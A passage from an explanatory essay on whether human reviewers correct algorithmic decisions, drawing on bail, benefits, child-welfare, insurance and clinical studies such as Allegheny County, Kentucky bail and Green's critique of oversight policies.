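| Right outputs spoiled | 10 | 54 | 0 |
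| Errors left | 60 | 148 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 6% | 0% |

Office B would have made fewer errors without any reviewers.

If all errors do equal harm, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. A benefits caseworker who overrules recommendations to suspend would need to be right in more than a third of those overrides if, as assumed earlier, a wrongful suspension does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment.

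The override rate limits the detection rate, because staff can't correct a wrong output without overriding it. If a tenth of outputs are wrong and staff override one in a hundred, they correct at most one wrong output in ten. A very low override rate is therefore a bad sign when the software is often wrong. A high rate is harder to interpret, because staff may be overriding correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

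An office can measure its staff's detection rate directly by planting errors. If it slips 50 wrong scores into the queue and staff catch 20, the detection rate is 40 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. The office can also wait for later outcomes, such as whether a claim turned out to be fraudulent, but a decision can make the outcome impossible to observe. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

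### Near-total acceptance

Polish job centres had one of the lowest override rates on record. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, they used software to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes three profiles, based on 24 pieces of data from registration and an interview. Two thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which received the most resources. About 30 per cent were placed in the third, for people with serious difficulties, and in practice local centres offered them little.

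Clerks had the final say, but early statistics suggested that they overrode just under 1 in 100 profiles. They mostly lacked the time to consider a case in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. They don't seem to have accepted the profiles out of trust in the software. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Training clerks to resist automation bias would hardly have helped, because many already doubted the tool.

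The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. During the interview, a clerk asked each person about their main obstacle to finding work and had to match the answer to one of 22 listed options. A clerk who wanted a particular profile could have picked the option that led to it, and the record would have shown no override.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. Clerks had the power to override the system, but this corrected very little of these problems. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided which data it would use. The government then planned to abolish it by December 2019.

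Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. In 2024 officials told The New York Times that police accepted about 95 per cent of the scores.

The newspaper also described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. That is alarming, but it doesn't show how often the software detects danger. Many women who report violence receive a low rating, so some killings would occur in that group even if the tool were good. Police protection may also have prevented killings among women with higher ratings. Researchers would need to know about the dangerous cases in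 which an officer raised the level and nobody died to work out how often officers catch a rating that is too low.

In January 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced a new version without the negligible level. Removing that level makes the most dangerous kind of underestimate impossible, which asking officers to be more sceptical could not do.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the American insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each claim with a list of procedures the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to its doctors to refuse. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At one minute per claim, the work would have taken 5,000 hours instead of about 100.

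Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it reviewed claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care. The timing matters, but patients could still be left with the bill. Whether a doctor considered the claim doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI.

Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. Under the insurance plans, a medical director had to decide whether care was medically necessary. The patients alleged that this decision was left to an algorithm, which the judge thought would conflict with the plans' wording. The judge considered only whether the allegations could support a lawsuit, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors had read.

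California's legislature responded to such practices with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars algorithms from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed after 1.2 seconds would plainly break this rule, but the law sets no minimum time, so an insurer whose doctors take 30 seconds could at least argue that they considered the file. State insurance law also generally does not cover health plans that large employers fund themselves.

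### Judges who often depart

Kentucky's judges, by contrast, often departed from what the algorithm's risk score implied. A 2011 law required them to consider the score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and fell below its original level within a couple of years. The median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time.

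The median judge did not simply rubber-stamp the default, but departing from it took almost no effort. Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a court employee described each case over the phone and the judge decided within minutes. To depart from the default, a judge only had to give a reason of a few words, such as "flight risk".

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that elections had more influence than the score. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails a harmless person. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, the jail population fell sharply after a similar reform. But in Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, the share of eligible offenders who benefited fell from 34 to 33 per cent after the state introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders who could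 avoid prison or jail, or serve a shorter jail sentence.

The recommendation still changed some decisions in Kentucky. The state was already calculating risk levels before the law took effect in June 2011. The law kept that calculation and added a recommendation against money bail for defendants who scored from 0 to 13 points. Those who scored 14 or more got no recommendation, so Albright could isolate its effect by comparing how bail changed on each side of the cutoff, using about 131,000 decisions.

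Decisions not to require money bail became about 50 per cent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made such decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in cases near the cutoff. This fits the small change in release rates, because some defendants who no longer had to pay would probably have found the money anyway.

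Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that a judge loses 10 points if a defendant released without money bail commits a crime or misses court, and loses 2 points by setting money bail, whatever the defendant would have done. The judge will release the defendant without money bail as long as the chance of misconduct is below 2/10, or 20 per cent. If being able to point to an official recommendation cuts the 10-point loss to 5, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. A defendant with a 30 per cent chance of misconduct is now released without money bail, although the judge's view of the defendant has not changed.

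The best support for this explanation comes from defendants who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges had little need for software to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share receiving lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. But the recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have thought they ought to follow it as the law's default, whether or not it protected them from blame.

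Either way, many decisions changed even though the evidence about the defendant stayed the same. If an office wants honest claimants to be paid, giving caseworkers a recommendation that protects them from blame may help more than asking them to think harder. If the software recommends wrongful suspensions, that protection could encourage those just as much.

### Do judges' overrides beat the algorithm?

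*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most careful study of whether overrides improve decisions. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the software's recommendations, including 54 per cent of those to detain and 12 per cent of those to release.

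A judge may override the software only because he or she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is not a mistake in prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers counted how many of those people missed court or faced arrest for a new crime, then estimated how many would have done so if the software had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

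That estimate is difficult because judges had detained some low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 14 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent see it from 15 per cent. If the trend continues, a judge who released them all would see it from 16 per cent. The researchers extended the real trends in the same way. Without the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the software.

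With it, they found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges chose their overrides no better than at random, much like Office B. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the software, though they overrode it about as often as the other judges. They differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also less accurate partly because they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after handling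 an unrelated case in which somebody else had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

These findings count against the assumption that a judge's discretion corrects the software, but the judges had little chance to deliberate. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes accuracy easier to measure than in sentencing or child protection, where a departure from the recommendation can reflect a legitimate aim that the software doesn't account for. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which ones were good, so the court could not simply have let only the best tenth override the software.

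Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct barely changed, so public scrutiny did not make the judges better at using the software. This matches the laboratory finding that people tend to do what their audience wants when they know what that is.

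### A hotline where staff caught errors

The strongest field evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool had given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If a child's score for the risk of later removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

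For some time the software wrongly read certain records as zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or, less often, too high. In effect, this gave the county an unplanned test of how workers responded to wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and examined what the workers had done.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. They therefore rejected mistaken marks somewhat more often than marks overall.

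They did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. This seems to have been good judgment, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

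De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions made this possible:

- Workers heard the call and could look up the records themselves, so they had the correct information even when the software did not.
- They had time to inspect it.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived.
- They could depart from the score, even if some departures needed approval.

The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have given workers a tidy summary that kept them from checking the records themselves, where the errors were visible.

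The county could not test these conditions separately, so nobody knows which ones mattered most. The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the tool should have displayed. It therefore shows that people can catch a data fault, which is easier than noticing that a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular family. The benefits caseworker with a letter about back pay faces something close to a data fault. A caseworker whose software misjudges everybody with irregular earnings has the harder task, and the Allegheny study gives less reason to expect people to succeed at it.

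### Field studies since 2025

More recent studies, several of them with random assignment, have begun to measure how people and software perform together. Their findings about the people are less discouraging than those from the research on bail judges, though not in every respect.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge received a risk assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that providing the assessment did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, but that replacing the judge with the software would have made them worse. This looks like the reverse of what Angelova and colleagues found, partly because the studies compared judges and software differently. Angelova and colleagues let the software match each judge's release rate, whereas the Wisconsin study used the software's recommendations unchanged, so the software could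 do worse by being too strict. A benefits office that never chooses its own threshold for suspension is closer to the Wisconsin case.

In Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection workers access to a risk tool for a randomly chosen set of reports. Children in those reports later had fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other reports. Because the study tested the tool and the workers together, it cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the workers' review, though the combined effect is what matters for a child's safety.

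In Kenya, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a language model during 39,849 patient visits at 15 primary care clinics. The model checked clinicians' notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study.

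Here the clinician proposes and the software checks, the reverse of the usual order, so somebody has thought about the patient before an output appears. The clinics also monitored how often staff left red warnings unresolved and worked with them to reduce the number. An office could copy this design by having a caseworker draft a decision from the file before software checks it and flags, for instance, that the draft ignores the employer's letter.

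Planted errors have remained harmful even as software has improved. In another 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave written cases and advice from a language model to doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in using AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate mistakes in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent for diagnosis, compared with about 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted mistakes. A doctor seeing a patient in person has more information than a written case provides.

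New evidence also bears on whether people keep the skill that lets them catch errors, which Allegheny left open. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain the drop. But if AI did cause it, an office's capable reviewers could gradually lose their skill even if the same people stayed.

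### Green's case against human oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), one of the best-known critiques of human review, predates these results. It surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

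Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies require. Many officials already have the authority to override algorithmic advice, but they often use that authority badly. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges make the opposite mistake, often overriding advice to release defendants. Explanations of the software can increase people's trust in its outputs, whether right or wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green adds that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

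The second criticism would matter even if reviewers improved. A promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and to blame someone else when the tool fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. According to Green, the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective who should have checked the match had not chosen to buy the system.

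Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be wrong even if the software were perfectly accurate and the reviewers were excellent. The agency would then consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the software is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
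|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy software | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's scheme, a benefits office should not use an untested fraud score when deciding whether suspicion is strong enough to stop someone's payments, because that decision takes a good deal of discretion. If the score proved trustworthy, the office would still need experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners, to show that caseworkers decide better with it. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the office's report. Green models this step on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

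The proposal sensibly puts the burden on the office, which chooses the software and can test it, rather than on the caseworker, who can do neither. It would also have required someone to ask whether clerks had time to disagree with the Polish system before it went live.

### Whether review can be designed and measured

Green's first criticism is strongest against rules that add a human reviewer and change nothing else. Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve review, and lists the Allegheny study as an exception to the general pattern. The Kenyan trial is further evidence that the order of work and active management can matter.

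The argument that staff cannot check a better predictor also goes a bit too far. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still check it by recognising the cases in which they have information it lacks. A caseworker may be worse than the score at ranking 1,000 claims by risk and still be right to overrule it after reading a payslip that the software never received. The best tenth of Angelova and colleagues' judges seem to have done something like this.

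Testing before adoption also cannot replace people entirely. Allegheny's fault appeared in the running system, when live database queries returned false zeros. A thorough evaluation of the original model could have missed it, but the hotline workers compensated for its errors for months without knowing the fault existed. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring after adoption, which would help if somebody notices that the live data are wrong.

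Approval by an institution could also become a rubber stamp. A council with twenty items on its agenda may accept a long technical report, possibly written with the vendor's help, as readily as a clerk accepts a profile. Green would answer that journalists, researchers and opponents can challenge a public report. They can rarely challenge individual reviews, because these are scattered across thousands of confidential files.

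The second criticism is harder to answer with better design, because good reviewers who make a tool safer also make it easier to defend, even if the agency should never have bought it. Measuring whether review works can at least stop an agency from claiming protection that its reviewers do not provide. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could make things worse for the people affected.

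Measured results sometimes support less human review. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each breast scan, and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. Compared with the standard practice of two readers for every scan, this found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading, and false alarms hardly increased. Requiring two human readers for every scan would have found fewer cancers, even though it would have sounded more protective. Few benefits offices have a test like a biopsy to check who was right, so they would have to rely more on planted errors.

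A benefits office with 22 caseworkers and 10,000 flagged claims a month could plant 110 wrong scores among them. If staff caught 40 per cent, the office would know its overall detection rate to within about nine percentage points. But each caseworker would see only five planted errors, and one who normally catches 40 per cent would miss all five about 8 per cent of the time. Even if all 22 were equally good, one or two would catch none in an average month. The office would need closer to a year of results to judge any one of them fairly.
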